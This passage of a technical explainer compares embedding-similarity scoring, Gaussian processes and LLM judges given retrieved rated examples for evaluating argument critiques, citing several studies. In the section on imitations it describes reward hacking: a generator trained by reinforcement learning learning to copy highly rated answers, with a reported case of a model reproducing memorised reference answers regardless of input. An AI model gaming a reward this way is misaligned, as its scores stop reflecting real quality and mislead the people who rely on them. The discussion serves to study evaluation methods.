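An embedding might have just two numbers, one for topic and one for soundness. A new, sound critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is at (0.9, 0.9). Among the rated examples, a weak critique of the same argument is at (0.9, 0.4), and a sound critique of approval voting is at (0.1, 0.9). With equal weights, the squared distances are 0.25 and 0.64, so the weak critique is closer. If training on ratings lowers the weight for topic to 0.1, the squared distances become 0.25 and about 0.06, and the sound critique is closer.

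Real embeddings have no number labelled "soundness". If no combination of their numbers tracks it, new weights can't help, and the team has to train the language model that produces the embeddings. With enough of this training, items sit close together only if they are similar in quality. The system is then effectively a reward model, because an item's position already reflects its quality and looking up neighbours only converts that position to the experts' scale.

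The two approaches can also coincide when the embedding is not trained. A Gaussian process that measures similarity by the dot product of two embeddings makes the same predictions as a regularised linear regression on those embeddings. The FineWeb-Edu filter uses essentially this method, with embeddings from a frozen model. Unlike plain nearest neighbours, the regression can learn from a few hundred ratings that some direction in the embedding correlates with quality on every topic.

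### Original work and imitations

Similarity scoring is also a poor way to find original work. Suppose one of the fifty critiques makes an excellent objection that no rated critique makes. Its nearest neighbours are critiques that share its vocabulary, and their ratings are weak evidence of its quality. A Gaussian process would give it a score of around 0.35, as in the last row of the earlier table, and rank it below a competent paraphrase of a familiar objection that scores 0.6. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, as some ensembles do, would lower its score further.

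The uncertainty is more useful for deciding what an expert should read. If the team ranks critiques by score plus two standard deviations, the original critique gets 0.35 + 0.60 = 0.95, and the familiar one, with a standard deviation of 0.15, gets 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. The expert would read the original critique first, although many critiques will be unfamiliar because they are nonsense.

Conversely, imitations can score too highly. A word-for-word copy of a critique rated 1 has a similarity of 1 to it, so its score will be close to the maximum. In best-of-n, the generator doesn't learn from the scores, so the harm is limited to a preference for conventional critiques. In reinforcement learning, the generator can learn to copy because copies score well. When Deng and colleagues removed the part of their reward that required a draft to match its reference answer in meaning, their model began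 to reproduce memorised answers from the reference set regardless of the input.

Requiring relevance makes copying harder, but a generator can still reuse the phrases and structure of highly rated items. Luo and colleagues tested their network against random errors and left deliberate exploitation for future work. A trained reward model can in principle be exploited in the same way, but the exploit is especially easy to find when scores are based on similarity to good examples.

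### Rated examples in a judge's prompt

A hybrid method uses similarity only to find relevant examples and has a language model judge do the scoring. A program retrieves the rated critiques closest to the new one and adds them to the judge's prompt with their ratings. With both Aunt Dahlia critiques in the prompt, the judge's score could reflect that the experts rejected the objection to the first premise and accepted the objection to the second. Close neighbours with opposite ratings are especially informative to a judge, even though averaging their ratings would be misleading.

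Cooper and colleagues report, without giving figures, that worked examples in the prompt can make models reason much more thoroughly and avoid some, but not all, failures like the one on Aunt Dahlia.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) measured the effect of one or two scored examples on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. The judge, GPT-5.4, rated four responses to each question from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

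| Prompt | One rating per response (%) | Average of eight ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| With a scored bad response | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| With a sentence on what to look for | 74.7 | 83.6 |

A scored good response brought accuracy to 72.4 percent for single ratings, helping less than a scored bad one. An example from a different category of questions worked equally well, so the judge was probably learning how to use the scale rather than what makes a response good. When eight ratings were averaged, the examples no longer helped, but the one-sentence criterion, such as a reminder to check for false claims, still did.

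This is a weak test of the hybrid because Lail and Markham chose the examples at random within a category instead of by similarity. The examples' scores also came from the judge's own model, so the prompt contained no human ratings that could have corrected the judge's standards.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project came closer, because its prompts did contain similar pairs with human labels. But adding those pairs gained only 0.9 points, and that gain measures how useful the resulting labels were for training rather than how accurate the judge was.

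Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested whether a few examples are enough for a model not trained as a judge or an assistant to evaluate its own answers. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base the examples and had it predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give Qwen's answers on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, it reached 0.50 to 0.70 on three benchmarks, well above random guessing, though it was often overconfident. There was no comparison with the same model given no examples, so the result doesn't show how much the examples contributed. The model may mainly have learned the format from them. Further training with 160 different prompts and GPT-5.4's scores raised agreement to between 0.61 and 0.75.

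The evidence for putting rated examples in the prompt is therefore mixed, and the best-measured gain disappeared when the judge's ratings were averaged. The method is easy to try, though. A team can run the same judge with and without retrieved examples on held-out arguments and compare both sets of scores with the experts' ratings. It should also try a prompt whose only change is a clearer rubric, since adding one sentence helped more than adding examples in Lail and Markham's test.

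Similarity can also help predict the judge's mistakes. Maia Polo and colleagues use a regression to correct a judge with a few human ratings, and it accepts embeddings as features, alongside simple ones such as length. If a judge overrates critiques in one region of the embedding space, the regression can lower its scores there. This would backfire for the Aunt Dahlia critiques, because Claude Opus 4 gave the failed one 0.9, and a correction learned from that mistake would also lower the score of the sound critique next to it.
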